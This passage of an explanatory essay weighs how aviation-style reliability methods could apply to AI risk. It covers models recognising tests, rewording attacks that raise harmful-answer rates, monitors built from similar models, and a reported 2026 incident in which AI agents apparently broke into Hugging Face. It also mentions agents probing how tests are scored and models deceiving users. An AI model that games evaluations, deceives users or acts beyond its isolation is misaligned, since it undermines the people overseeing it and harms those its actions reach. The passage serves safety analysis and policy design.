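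Simulating real conversations is the most promising remedy so far. In the simulations, signs of test recognition appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The main study covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out business customers and programming agents. For agents, OpenAI tried using a second model to imitate the responses of software tools. When that model had enough information about the original environment, a judge picked its imitations as the real responses 49.5 percent of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart.

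Such tests are harder for outsiders to run because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see real conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of older chats instead. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the collection was still useful.

Adversarial users cause a different kind of mismatch. Unlike the weather an airplane meets, people may deliberately search for an AI model's weakest point, sometimes trying thousands of times. Boeing's accident statistics leave out the comparable threats to aircraft, sabotage and hijacking. If a prompt produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting them. A better prompt may need far fewer attempts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards.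 For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3. The first figure is far too small for the researchers to have checked, but increases of several orders of magnitude were common.

An average over prompts therefore depends heavily on which prompts the analyst expects. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often ten open-weight models and two leading commercial ones consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the assumed mix of prompts. Jones and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that test prompts and real ones come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt, though they say neither has to be true in practice.

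Models also change too quickly to build up a long record. Williams and colleagues' data cover four versions of GPT-5 in about eight months, or roughly two months each. A fleet that runs 10^9 hours a year would complete 170 million hours in two months. If no catastrophe occurred in that time, an analyst could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1.8 × 10^-8 per hour, which is almost two million times the limit in the illustrative calculation. Under Daniels and Tudor's rule that a reliability claim holds only for the same program, used in the same way, the analyst could not add the versions' records together. How people use a model also changes while it is in service. For many of the 20 behaviors, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more during the life of one version than between one version and the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain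 some of that.

### Which parts of the method could carry over

Starting with a total risk budget requires none of the missing data, because the budget is a decision about how much risk to tolerate. It would also stop each developer from comparing its own model with a world that already contains its rivals' models. But somebody would have to divide the budget among developers. If five developers shared 10^-3 per year equally, each would get 2 × 10^-4, and a sixth would reduce every share to about 1.7 × 10^-4. Aviation has never had to do this, because each new airplane type gets the same hourly limits regardless of how many types are already flying. Developers in different countries would also have to accept the same budget. And since nobody could tell when a developer had used up its share, a budget could lead to official approval of risks that no one had measured.

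Stricter limits for worse outcomes look more practical, at least for the milder outcomes. A regulator could allow a model to deceive users about its work in at most one of every 100,000 conversations, require a forecast of the rate before release, and check the forecast against real traffic within weeks. Even a limit of one in a billion queries could in principle be checked quickly, because people send models several billion queries a day. But that limit would be too loose for catastrophes, because at that rate models would together cause several a day.

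Severity also depends on what the model can access. An agent that tries to work out how a test is scored is only a nuisance on an isolated computer, but it is a danger if it can use the open internet. Developers would have to repeat the classification whenever they gave a model new tools or permissions, much as Boeing needed to reconsider MCAS when giving it more control over the stabilizer.

The ban on catastrophic single failures may be the most useful part for AI, because it doesn't require estimating a probability. Developers would have to assume that the model will at some point do the most harmful thing it can, and show that something else would prevent a catastrophe. Under the FAA's broad definition of a single failure, a model and a monitor built from a similar model would count as one safeguard unless the developer could show that they fail independently. Agents are valuable partly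 because they can act without waiting for approval, so a strict rule would keep them away from much of the work that their developers want to sell. Supporters of the ban could answer that aviation has always accepted the added weight and expense of redundant channels.

Numerical forecasts can still help people judge a system if the forecasters have a good track record. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results and published the 21-fold miss along with the successes. A developer that did this for every release would give regulators some basis for trusting its next forecast. But that record would cover everyday failures, and skill at forecasting those may not extend to failures that happen once in a billion uses. An estimate of zero may only mean that the method found nothing. So it would make sense to treat a high estimate as a reason to stop and a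 low one as weak grounds for going ahead.

The 2026 break-ins are a good argument for mandatory incident reporting. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A requirement to report within days might have prompted victims and developers to share information sooner, and other laboratories could have checked whether their own agents were isolated. Mandatory reporting could also make the companies that monitor their agents most carefully look the most dangerous, because they would report the most incidents. Regulators could reduce this unfairness by requiring every developer to also report how many hours its agents ran and how much of their activity it monitored.
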